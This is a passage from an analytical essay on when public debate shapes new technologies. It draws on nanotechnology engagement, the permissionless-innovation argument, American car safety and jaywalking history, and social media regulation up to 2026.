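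Asilomar is also weak evidence for *public* debate. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) identifies the meeting's legacy as the model of scientists governing themselves. Cambridge is the better precedent for upstream engagement, because ordinary residents examined the research and changed the rules. The city later became a major centre of biotechnology. Companies might have come anyway to be near Harvard and MIT, but the ordinance evidently did not drive them away.

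### Nanotechnology in the 2000s

Nanotechnology gave supporters a chance to apply these ideas from the beginning. In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering called for a public debate before people's positions became entrenched. British ministers agreed and said openly that they wanted to avoid repeating the conflict over genetically modified crops. In the United States, a 2003 law had already required the federal nanotechnology programme to seek public input through means such as citizens' panels.

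Many deliberation exercises followed. In 2005 about twenty residents of West Yorkshire formed a "NanoJury", whose sponsors included Greenpeace and a Cambridge University research centre. Their requests included plain labels on products containing manufactured nanoparticles. In 2008 an American forum brought together 74 people at six sites to discuss using nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. Both groups made thoughtful recommendations, but no public body had committed to acting on them.

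France held the largest debate, with 17 public meetings planned between October 2009 and February 2010. Protesters who saw the process as a sham disrupted many of them, and the organisers had to cancel some. France now makes companies register the nanomaterials they produce or import, but its parliament had already provided for that register in August 2009, two months before the debate opened.

A smaller British exercise had the clearest influence on a decision. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council held public workshops before it chose the topics for a round of funding on nanotechnology in medicine. Participants favoured prevention and early diagnosis, but were wary of devices that would diagnose and treat patients automatically, because these took control away from the patient. The council used these preferences, along with scientific advice, to decide what to fund.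 The subject was narrow, but the council had not yet spent the money, and it both ran the workshops and made the funding decision.

Enthusiasm had cooled by then. The physicist Richard Jones observed in *Uncertainties about public engagement*, on the blog Soft Machines, that Demos was much less confident in its next report on the subject than in its 2004 pamphlet. Rogers-Hayden (2007) warned in *Moving engagement upstream* that engagement may be token, intentionally or not, if it comes too late to affect decisions that commercial commitments have locked in.

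Nanotechnology never became "the next GM". A likelier explanation than early public engagement is that it reached people as many unremarkable improvements to sunscreens, coatings and electronics, with no trigger event to connect them. Supporters might credit the engagement, but most people never took part in it or heard of it. American surveys in the late 2000s repeatedly found that about two thirds of adults had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology itself.

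### The case for trying first

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the fullest defence of the opposing view in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He criticised "trial without error", the demand that nobody try something until they have shown it is safe. People learn much of what they know about safety by using things, so the demand prevents the learning needed to meet it. He also argued that the same thing usually brings both danger and safety. A vaccine injures a few people and protects many, so banning it to prevent the injuries also removes the protection.

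Wildavsky therefore preferred *resilience*, the ability to absorb surprises and recover from them, to *anticipation*, the attempt to prevent harms in advance. A society can imagine far more dangers than it can guard against. If it spends heavily on preventing speculative ones, it has less wealth and knowledge to deal with those that occur.

The policy analyst Adam Thierer turned this into a rule of thumb in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. In his view, courts, insurers, consumer law and narrow rules can deal with most problems as they emerge. His model is American policy towards the commercial internet in the 1990s, when officials chose not to require approval for new online services.

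The case rests on three premises: early fears are poor predictions, delay has victims whom nobody sees, and society can correct its mistakes. A simple calculation shows how they depend on one another. Suppose that an early debate delays a useful technology by d years, and that the technology would save B lives a year. Suppose also that the debate has a probability q of preventing a flaw that would otherwise kill h people a year for the T years it takes to discover and fix it. The delay saves lives on balance if

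q × h × T > d × B

Suppose early debate delays a technology by two years, and the technology would save 200 lives a year. The delay then loses 400 lives. If the debate has a 5% chance of preventing a flaw that would kill 1,000 people a year, it saves an expected 50 lives for each year the flaw would have lasted. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the flaw would take more than eight years to fix. If society could fix it in three, early debate would save an expected 150 lives and lose 400.

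If fears seldom come true, q is small. Recombinant DNA supports Wildavsky, but one case cannot establish a general rate, whether it is a failed prediction or a correct warning. Supporters of upstream engagement also reply that prediction is not their main aim. SKAPE's *When should funders talk about new technologies?* reports that people in public dialogues repeatedly ask who will benefit and who will pay if things go wrong. Answering those questions takes some guesswork too, but who owns the patents and who chose the research priorities are facts about the present that people can debate without a forecast.

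The argument about unseen victims is stronger. An official who approves a harmful drug will hear from the families of those it harms, whereas people who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it could have saved them. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious. Wilsdon and Willis mention a survey in which scientists named vaccination, the contraceptive pill and the internet among the achievements that precaution would have prevented. The survey asked only for examples of this kind, so it is weak evidence of how often precaution blocks useful technologies.

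The best reply is that debate need not cause delay. If people discuss a technology while researchers are still developing it, as Guston and Sarewitz proposed, the delay d may be close to zero. A moratorium does cause delay. For the restricted DNA experiments, it lasted almost two years, from the 1974 letter to the NIH guidelines. The delay probably did little harm in the case of insulin, because diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, but a pause in work on an untreatable disease could do much more.

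### When a mistake cannot be undone

The premise that society can correct its mistakes matters most, because T may be very long. A British factory inspector documented the hazards of working with asbestos in 1898, but the European Union did not ban it until about a century later. If a flaw lasted a hundred years, early debate in the calculation above would be worth 5,000 lives, compared with 400 lost to the delay. Wilsdon and Willis cite asbestos to answer the charge of excessive caution. The example is a good answer to Thierer's confidence in later correction, but a weaker argument for citizens' panels, because an official had already issued the warning and no authority was willing to act on it.

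Some harms cannot be corrected later, such as the extinction of a species or the release of an organism that nobody can recapture. Wildavsky and Thierer both acknowledge this. Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people understand a danger well and know how to prevent it. Thierer accepts precaution where a harm is highly probable, immediate and catastrophic or irreversible. These exceptions leave out harms that are irreversible but poorly understood, as the potential harms of recombinant DNA appeared to be in 1974. Someone also has to judge in advance whether a technology falls under an exception, which requires some early debate, at least among experts.

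The two camps' methods are more alike than their slogans. Guston and Sarewitz recommend small, informed steps, adjusted as results come in, and they cite Wildavsky in support. The DNA guidelines worked in much the same way. Scientists began with contained experiments on weakened bacteria, watched what happened and loosened the rules. This was trial and error with precautions that kept the possible errors small. The remaining disagreement is about who has to give permission for the first step.

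Restrictions can be hard to undo as well. The Kenyan scholar Calestous Juma made this point with historical cases in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). When margarine began to compete with butter in the United States, dairy interests attacked it as unhealthy and fraudulent. Congress taxed it in 1886 and did not repeal the tax until 1950. Several states required sellers to dye it pink. Juma argued that people resist the loss of income, status or identity more than novelty itself, and that established industries often present such losses as dangers to the public.

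This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to invite objections to a technology early, when its competitors are well organised and its future users do not yet know they will use it. But margarine was already on sale when the dairy industry went to Congress, and the industry won by lobbying. A panel of randomly chosen citizens given balanced evidence would probably be harder to capture than a legislature. Juma did not oppose public discussion, and he wanted governments to spread the benefits of innovation more widely so that fewer people had reason to fight it. His cases are better evidence for making restrictions easy to revise than against early debate. NIH could relax its guidelines within a few years partly because its director had planned for constant revision from the start.

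### Whether invited publics change anything

Critics on the left object instead that consulting the public rarely changes decisions. The campaign group Corporate Watch argues that such exercises are unlikely to influence technologies meaningfully, because economic and political power lies elsewhere. Wilsdon and Willis themselves found that most earlier attempts had no link to the choices of scientists, firms or ministers. For example, a British citizens' conference on plant biotechnology in 1994 had no clear way to influence policy. This evidence comes from individual cases and informed opinion rather than a count of how often consultation succeeds, but the nanotechnology exercises mostly fit the pattern.

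If the complaint is right, it undermines both sides, because panels that are ignored can neither improve a technology nor obstruct it. The exceptions are therefore the most useful cases. In Cambridge, the city council could have banned the research, and in the medical funding exercise, the research council controlled the money. Public views made a difference in both cases because the body that asked for them had power over the next step and had not yet decided how to use it.

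Even when public deliberation influences research, it may not end opposition to it. *“Interactive Technology Assessment” and Beyond* (Lemaire, Moneyron and Masson, 2010) describes a French trial of vines genetically modified to resist a virus. A local committee with members from many interested groups worked on the trial for seven years, and the scientists redesigned the experiment as a result. Activists who rejected the whole process destroyed the vines in August 2010.

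Joyce Tait, a British researcher on science policy, doubts that early engagement can settle much, because public opinion shifts with the latest events and media campaigns. According to the Innogen Centre's (2010) summary, Tait also thinks societies should consider carefully when one group's values may restrict other people's freedom of choice. Twenty jurors in Yorkshire had no obvious right to decide what everyone else could buy. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012) defends engagement as a more rigorous and more democratic way to make social choices about biotechnology. On that view, a panel without a veto can still be useful by exposing assumptions and neglected options. That largely answers Tait's worry about freedom of choice, but ministers and companies remain free to ignore the panel's findings.

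## Can debate after mass adoption still change a technology? The car in the United States

Wildavsky and Thierer both assume that society can usually correct a technology after people have adopted it. Two controversies over the American car test that assumption. In the 1910s and 1920s, city residents fought over whether cars had any special claim to the street. In 1965 and 1966, senators and the press examined how manufacturers built cars. Both controversies led to binding decisions, but only the second changed the car itself. The first mostly changed the rules for pedestrians.

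### How fast cars spread

Americans registered 8,000 cars in 1900 and 458,377 in 1910, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997), which relies partly on estimates. *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (US Census Bureau, 2003) lists registrations alongside population, deaths and distance driven. The last two columns below cover all motor vehicles, including trucks.

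| Year | Cars registered | Cars per 1,000 people | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 | 0.1 | 36 | 36.0 |
| 1910 | 458,000 | 5 | 1,599 | 44.7 |
| 1920 | 8.1 million | 76 | 12,155 | 25.5 |
| 1923 | 13.3 million | 118 | 17,870 | 21.0 |
| 1929 | 23.1 million | 190 | 29,592 | 15.0 |
| 1945 | 25.8 million | 193 | 26,785 | 10.7 |
| 1961 | 63.4 million | 347 | 36,285 | 4.9 |
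| 1966 | 78.1 million | 400 | 50,894 | 5.5 |
| 1976 | 110.2 million | 507 | 45,523 | 3.3 |
| 2001 | 137.6 million | 483 | 42,116 | 1.5 |

Cars per person passed the 10% marker in 1923 and the 50% marker in 1976. Households are the better denominator, since a family could share a car. The average household had a little over four people in the early 1920s, so there was roughly one car for every ten households in 1915 and one for every two in 1923. The share of households with a car was somewhat lower, because some households had two cars and businesses owned others, and it probably passed 50% later in the 1920s. By 1966 there was more than one car per household on average. The first controversy therefore took place while ownership was rising from 10% to 50% of households, and the second came about four decades after it passed 50%.

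Driving became less deadly per mile during the 1920s, but people drove so many more miles that deaths more than doubled. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians.

### Who belonged in the street

The historian Peter Norton has done the most detailed work on the first controversy. According to his *Street Rivals* (2007), most Americans in 1910 regarded the street as a public space where anyone could walk, sell goods or play, so long as they did not endanger or obstruct others. In 1906, the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour, which removed the car's main advantage over a horse, its speed.

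The courts mostly agreed with the pedestrians. A Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city, not to "the automobilists", and in 1921 an Illinois judge struck down Joliet's rule that people must cross at crosswalks. According to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, a New York traffic judge explained in 1923 that driving is a privilege, which the state may restrict or withdraw. City safety parades included floats that showed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to children who had died in the streets.

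Historians disagree about how the car won despite opposition. Scott Bottles, writing about Los Angeles, concluded that "the public decided" to make driving easier as an alternative to mass transit. Clay McShane gave more weight to planners and motoring groups, who wanted to rebuild cities for cars before most residents owned one. Norton argues that the industry first had to change people's idea of what a street was for. The letters, rulings and editorials he cites prove that opposition to the car was open and respectable. They don't show how many people shared it, so the one vote a large city held on the question is unusually valuable evidence.

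### The Cincinnati vote of 1923

Cincinnati tried a compromise in 1917. According to Cincinnati Magazine, the city limited cars to 8 miles an hour in the business district and 15 in residential districts, and in return confined pedestrians to sidewalks and crosswalks. Drivers generally ignored the limits, and deaths kept rising.

In June 1922 a committee announced a petition for an ordinance requiring every car in the city to carry a governor, a device that would keep it from going faster than 25 miles an hour. The police would seal the device so owners could not tamper with it. The ordinance would have made a speed limit impossible to ignore, but it did not demand slower driving than the law already did, since 25 miles an hour was three times the 1917 limit for the business district.

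Norton reports that 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed the petitions, which he dates to 1923. In an interview for 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, he added that he could not swear the signers were all real people.

A lawyer chaired the committee, whose other members were two railway employees, a letter carrier and the president of a rubber company. All of the committee's money, $1,392.66, came from Walter Pentlarge, a manufacturer of barrel stoppers who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. The opposing campaign raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, more than five times as much. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council opposed the ordinance.

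Supporters told voters that the ordinance might save their children's lives. Opponents bought full-page advertisements warning that it would build "a wall around the city", because visitors could not drive in without a speed governor. Estate agents predicted falling property values, and a congressman predicted that the courts would refuse to enforce the ordinance. Opponents also pointed out that a driver going downhill could shift into neutral and coast faster than the governor allowed.

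On 6 November 1923 the ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012, with 87% against.

The ordinance's defeat is weak evidence that the public had already accepted the car. Ballotpedia's *Ohio 1923 ballot measures* records that Ohio voters rejected four of six statewide measures that day, one of them with 77% against, so the defeat may partly reflect a general inclination to vote no. The petition also suggests much wider sympathy for the ordinance than the vote does, since reportedly three times as many people signed it as voted for the ordinance. Some signatures may have been false, and some signers may have been unable to vote or may only have wanted the question on the ballot. Others presumably changed their minds during the campaign.

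The imbalance in money may explain some of those changes of mind, but probably not the result. At the same turnout, the ordinance would have won only 39% of the vote even if all 42,000 signers had voted yes. To cause the defeat, the opposing campaign would also have had to win over many people who had never signed.

The weakness of the proposal explains more. Cincinnati was trying to regulate cars that crossed its boundary every day, and the governor it proposed failed on hills. People who wanted slower cars could still vote against this proposal. Speed governors also still had support after the vote. In a 1926 survey that Norton cites, 318 police chiefs wanted them on cars in their cities and 161 did not, though the speeds they suggested averaged about 35 miles an hour. The vote is good evidence that Cincinnati did not want this ordinance. Nobody had asked residents whether they wanted to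 give up their own right to the street, so the vote is poor evidence of that.

### How jaywalking rules moved the blame

The industry won, but the campaign had frightened it. Norton thinks the Cincinnati campaign, more than any other experience, persuaded manufacturers, dealers and motoring clubs that they had to redefine the street as a place for cars, where pedestrians were responsible for their own safety.

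They already had a word for the purpose, "jaywalking". A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and by 1909 Chicago drivers were complaining of "jay walking". The term was offensive enough that the *New York Times* objected in 1915 when the city's police commissioner used it for anyone who crossed in the middle of a block. Safety campaigns made it familiar. In San Francisco in 1920, campaigners pulled pedestrians into mock outdoor courtrooms and lectured them before a crowd. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1921, Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people that they were jaywalking. One couple collected about 15 of the cards by deliberately crossing outside the crosswalks.

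After the Cincinnati vote, the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, set up an accident news service. Local newspapers filled in its forms about each crash, and it sent back statistics on who was to blame. Before any forms had arrived, George Graham, the manufacturer behind the plan, announced that they would show pedestrians to be at fault in most accidents. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents. Norton's search of five large newspapers found the word in 119 articles from all the years up to 1922, and in 124 from 1924 alone.

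Los Angeles wrote the new attitude into law. A commission dominated by motoring interests hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft a traffic code, which took effect in January 1925. McClintock said openly that the old rule giving everyone equal rights in all parts of the roadway had to give way to modern transport. Downtown, pedestrians now had to stay within crosswalks and obey signals or face a fine. Where there was no signal, they could raise a hand to stop traffic, but few tried because they did not believe drivers would stop.

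The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while radio stations explained the rules every night for a week. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders and relied on bystanders' laughter to discourage them. Other cities copied the code, and by 1930, Norton finds, most people accepted, some grudgingly, that streets were chiefly for motor vehicles, which counts as a settlement in this report's sense.

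Norton's evidence clearly shows what the industry intended and did. The effect of its publicity is less certain, because other pressures pushed the same way. Cincinnati had restricted pedestrians six years before its vote on speed governors, and the number of drivers was growing every year. Norton points out that a fast car could clear pedestrians from a street without any change in opinion. But consumer choices alone did not produce the settlement, because one side wrote the model code and supplied the accident statistics.

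### The argument over how manufacturers built cars

For the next three decades, official safety work concentrated on drivers and roads. In May 1946 President Truman addressed a highway safety conference of 2,000 officials, engineers and civic leaders, and complained that in some states anyone could buy a driving licence for 25 cents at a drugstore. This large, organised deliberation produced a programme of driver education, licensing, law enforcement and better road design, but it hardly touched the design of the car. Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* reports that the accepted wisdom of the period included the belief that the car industry should set its own rules.

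In April 1959 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, and Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published separate articles arguing that engineers already knew how to build safer cars but manufacturers were not doing so. Ford had marketed a model with extra safety features in 1956, but it sold badly, and the industry stopped advertising safety.

Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in November 1965. It attacked the handling of General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair, but its more general argument was about how, in a crash, the occupants of any car are thrown against the inside of it. Nader told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that drivers will always make mistakes, so people need a "second line of defense" in a car that protects them when it crashes.

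The subcommittee had opened its hearings in March 1965, eight months before the book was published. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) recounts how the issue then became a national scandal. General Motors had retained an attorney, who hired private detectives to look for material to discredit Nader. They asked his friends and relatives about his politics and private life, and two men followed him into a Senate office building. On 22 March 1966 the company's president, James Roche, apologised at a televised hearing, and the book became a bestseller.

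President Johnson had already sent Congress a safety bill on 2 March, so some law was likely even without the scandal, but the scandal helps to explain why Congress passed a stronger one. The Senate approved the vehicle safety bill by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 317 to 0, and Johnson signed it on 9 September along with a companion act on state highway safety programmes. For the first time, the federal government could tell manufacturers how safe a new car had to be. A trade newspaper complained that the law stripped the industry of its freedom, but a Ford vice president who had represented the manufacturers at the hearings called it "constructive legislation".

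### How many lives the laws saved

Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 5.5 in 1966 to 1.5 in 2001. The Nation's *On 50th Anniversary of Ralph Nader's 'Unsafe at Any Speed'* (2015) publicised an estimate by the Center for Auto Safety, which Nader helped to found, that this decline had averted 3.5 million deaths over 50 years. The Center reached that figure by assuming that the death rate would otherwise have stayed at its 1966 level.

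That assumption is hard to defend. The rate fell by about 3.9% a year from 1921 to 1961, before any federal standard. It then rose for five years, and from 1966 to 2001 it fell by about 3.6% a year. If it had resumed its earlier pace of decline in 1966, it would have reached about 1.4 by 2001, slightly below the actual figure. The long-run trend is therefore not evidence that the laws sped up progress. The laws may still have helped, because the sources of the earlier gains may have been running out and the laws may have restarted the decline.

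Studies of individual safety features give better evidence. Government researchers have tested how much each feature reduces the risk of death, and Kahane combined their results in a statistical model in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which grew out of the 1966 laws, now estimates in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that these features prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019.

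The agency's announcement credits its standards with saving all of these lives, but manufacturers introduced some of the features voluntarily. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, attribute 63% of the net benefits to the federal requirements. If about the same share applies to lives saved, a rough estimate is that the requirements saved somewhat more than half a million people.

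The agency is assessing its own work, and it doesn't deserve all the credit. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reports an earlier version of the estimate, covering 1960 to 2012, in which seat belts accounted for more than 330,000 of the 613,501 lives saved. Belts help only people who wear them, so state laws on belt use and changes in habit also contributed. Even if the true figure were half as large, a binding decision made long after most households had cars would have changed the technology and saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

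### Why the debate changed cars but not dependence on them

Between 1966 and 2001, deaths per mile driven fell by 73%, but annual deaths fell by only 17% because Americans were driving three times as many miles. There were more cars per person, and the average vehicle covered about a quarter more miles a year. The safety laws were not meant to reduce driving.

Car design was easier to correct than dependence on cars because cars wear out. As owners replace them, a standard for new models reaches most of the traffic within a couple of decades. Dependence was entrenched because Americans had spent the four decades after 1930 rebuilding their cities around the car. Reducing it would have meant changing where people lived, worked and shopped.

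The dispute of the 1920s, when about half of all households still had no car, came closest to the question of dependence on cars. The critics lost, although they started earlier than Nader and had the sympathy of many judges and editors. They were asking drivers to give up speed, the main reason for buying a car. Nader's proposals let people drive as much as they liked, and no member of Congress voted against the vehicle safety bill.

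## Was late debate unavoidable? Social media

Juries and state attorneys general in the United States began to force changes on social media companies in 2026, about 15 years after half of the country's adults had joined a platform. If nobody could have known the harms until most people used the platforms, social media is a clear example of the Collingridge dilemma. If companies and officials knew about the harms and did little, better foresight would not have helped much.

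### How quickly Americans joined

In *Social Network Sites* (2007), danah boyd and Nicole Ellison date the first recognisable social network to 1997, when SixDegrees.com let people create profiles and list their friends. MySpace opened in 2003 and Facebook in 2004. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has tracked adults' use of social media since 2005 and has surveyed teenagers separately.

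| Year | Adults using social media | Teenagers using social media |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5% | no figure |
| 2006 | 11% | 55% of those online |
| 2008 | about 25% | 65% of those online |
| 2011 | 50% | 80% of those online |
| 2015 | 65% | 76% of all teenagers |
| 2021 | 72% | no comparable figure |

The share of adults using social media passed 10% in 2006 and 50% in 2011. By 2006, more than nine in ten teenagers were online and about half of all teenagers used social media. Measuring the lag from adult adoption therefore understates the delay for teenagers by about five years.

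More recent surveys measure the use of each platform separately. In *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, Gottfried and Park (2025) found that 84% of adults used YouTube, 71% Facebook and 50% Instagram.

The platforms also changed as they spread, much as the bicycle did. Facebook added its news feed in 2006, the "like" button in 2009 and videos that play automatically in 2013. Some features that parents now complain about did not exist by the time half of teenagers had joined.

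### Two laws older than the platforms

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message. Because Prodigy removed some offensive posts, the court treated it as a publisher. An earlier ruling had spared a rival that screened nothing, so together the rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate. Congress responded in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it protects services that remove material in good faith. In 1997 a federal appeals court extended the protection to services that leave a harmful post up after someone complains.

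The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act followed in 1998. It requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Julie Jargon reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2019 that the law's sponsor, Edward Markey, had wanted the age to be 16 but met opposition from online retailers and civil liberties groups. A general-audience site had to comply only if it actually knew a user was under 13, so companies faced less legal risk if they didn't know users' ages.

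These binding decisions came ten and eight years before social media reached 10% of adults. They set the terms on which the platforms grew, as the rulings of nineteenth-century judges had done for factory owners. But Congress had been thinking about message boards and commercial websites, and nobody had yet deliberated about social media.

### The early disputes were about strangers and privacy

Specialists raised concerns early. In *Information Revelation and Privacy in Online Social Networks* (2005), Ralph Gross and Alessandro Acquisti examined the Facebook profiles of more than 4,000 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Many students revealed enough information to help a stalker or an identity thief, and hardly any had changed the permissive default privacy settings.

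Public controversy began the next year. Hundreds of thousands of Facebook users joined groups protesting the news feed, which broadcast their activity to their friends. Newspapers and politicians worried more about sexual predators. In July 2006 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 to require most schools and libraries with federal internet funding to restrict children's access to social networks, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

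Parents also went to court. A 13-year-old Texan had joined MySpace by claiming to be 18, and a man who contacted her through the site sexually assaulted her. Her mother sued MySpace for failing to check ages. In 2008 a federal appeals court dismissed the case under Section 230 because it found that the claim really concerned MySpace's role as a publisher.

In 2008, 49 state attorneys general and MySpace agreed to set up an expert task force on children's safety, which was an early example of organised deliberation. The task force concluded that children were more likely to be bullied by other young people than approached by predators. Some of the attorneys general objected that it had played down the danger.

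Debate about social media therefore began while only about one adult in ten used it. But the concerns raised then were poor predictors of the later complaints. The House bill would have kept social networks out of schools without changing how the networks handled data or held people's attention.

### Why the Cambridge Analytica scandal came late

Officials had described the privacy problem long before it became a scandal. In November 2011 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, charged that Facebook had misled users about how much of their personal data outside apps could obtain. Facebook agreed to an order barring further deception.

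In 2014 a researcher used a Facebook app to collect data on its users and their friends, then passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. The data covered as many as 87 million people, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). *The Guardian* reported part of the story in December 2015, with little effect. Fuller reports in March 2018 caused an international scandal. By then Cambridge Analytica had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and Facebook had told Congress that Russian posts might have reached 126 million Americans.

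The 2016 election triggered the public debate about social media, though the evidence that social media changed the election result is weak. Eady and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter users' exposure to the main Russian influence campaign with changes in their attitudes and voting, and found no meaningful relationship. A privacy flaw that the FTC had already documented attracted wide attention only after people connected it to a shocking political event.

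The penalties took even longer. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. New Mexico sued the company, now called Meta, in 2021, and in September 2026 a jury found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders misleading. A judge then ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion. The Straits Times reports that Meta will appeal.

The table compares some of these American events with adoption among adults. The last row covers design changes that Meta agreed to in August 2026, subject to court approval.

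| Event | Stage of debate | Against 10% (2006) | Against 50% (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (1996) | Binding decision | 10-year lead | 15-year lead |
| Privacy study of students (2005) | Expert warning | 1-year lead | 6-year lead |
| House vote on schools (2006) | Public controversy | Same year | 5-year lead |
| Child safety task force (2008) | Organised deliberation | 2-year lag | 3-year lead |
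| Cambridge Analytica scandal (2018) | Public controversy | 12-year lag | 7-year lag |
| Design changes for teenagers (2026) | Binding decision, if approved | 20-year lag | 15-year lag |

### What researchers knew about mental health

Early evidence on mental health was scarce and sometimes misleading. In *Internet Paradox* (1998), Robert Kraut and colleagues followed 169 people in Pittsburgh through their first year or two online. Heavier internet use was associated with small increases in loneliness and depression, but most of these effects had disappeared when the researchers followed up. A government that restricted the internet because of the first study would have done so because of effects that were mostly temporary.

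There was also less teenage distress to explain before the 2010s. In surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of American high-school girls reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021.

Researchers still disagree about how much of that rise social media caused. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that this average combined boys with girls and television with social media. For girls' social media use in the same surveys, they found associations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, which would account for 1% to 4% of the variation. Neither analysis can show whether social media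 makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more.

Studies closer to an experiment find small harms. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses Facebook's college-by-college rollout in the United States between 2004 and 2006 to estimate its effect on students. Facebook's arrival worsened their mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. A change of that size would leave a student who started at the median with worse mental health than about 53% of students. Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid some Facebook users to leave for four weeks and found that their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. Both studies concern adults, and the early Facebook lacked many of today's features.

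Official reviews of this evidence differ partly over the burden of proof. In May 2023, the US Surgeon General warned that nobody could conclude social media was sufficiently safe for children. That December, a committee of the National Academies found that the research did not show social media had changed adolescent health across the population. Both statements are compatible with a small average harm and more serious harm to some teenagers. That pattern is not strong evidence that social media explains most of the rise in girls' distress.

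The college study relied on student health surveys from the 2000s. Researchers could therefore have made a similar estimate more than a decade before 2022, but nobody had analysed the surveys in this way.

### What the companies knew

Companies had better data than outsiders. In 2010 Moira Burke and two Facebook employees combined a survey of about 1,200 users with the site's activity records, and reported that people who mostly read others' posts were lonelier. In January 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether the emotional tone of the posts they saw affected what they wrote. The effect was tiny, but the study showed that the company could test emotional effects by experiment.

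In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. In one study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that for 11 of the 12 problems studied, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The documents recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram's influence, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

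Court filings made public in November 2025 described a Meta experiment from around 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results, and the company said the method was flawed. Participants' expectations may have influenced their answers, but publication would have let other researchers judge that.

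Meta's research gave the company good reason to investigate further and to tell the public, several years before the public learned of it. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., quoted by News From The States, says the research "confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful," but that overstates what it showed about mental health.

### Orben's cycle of technology panics

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Orben offers an explanation that does not depend on concealment. She compares social media with radio, which alarmed American parents in the 1930s and 1940s. A 1941 study classified more than half of the children it examined as severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Television and video games later caused similar alarm.

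Orben describes a cycle in four stages. A new medium changes children's lives, and adults worry. Politicians ask scientists for answers, which is easier than regulating. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect children, so they start again with basic questions, such as whether more hours of use are associated with worse health. Before they make much progress, another medium attracts public concern and funding, and the cycle restarts.

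This is a good reason to doubt early claims of disaster, but it does not show that current fears are wrong. Radio did not adapt to each child's behaviour, and evidence that one medium was harmless does not show that another is. Orben's account shows that some of the ignorance was avoidable, since a lasting research programme could have had methods ready when Facebook appeared. She and J. Nathan Matias argued in *Science* in 2025 that research still moves too slowly to guide policy, and that companies make this worse by controlling the data.

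### New laws in Europe and Australia

The European Union proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020 and adopted it in October 2022. The act's strictest duties, which include assessing risks to children and giving researchers access to data, apply to services with at least 45 million users in the EU, about 10% of its population. These duties are therefore designed to begin only after mass adoption. This spares small firms the cost of complying, but a new platform can reach tens of millions of people first.

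Britain published a green paper on internet safety in October 2017 and passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, so almost eight years of the delay came after ministers had taken up the problem.

Australia was much faster. Its parliament passed a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill. A Senate committee gave the public roughly a day to comment on the bill. The rule took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep younger children from holding accounts, and neither children nor parents face penalties.

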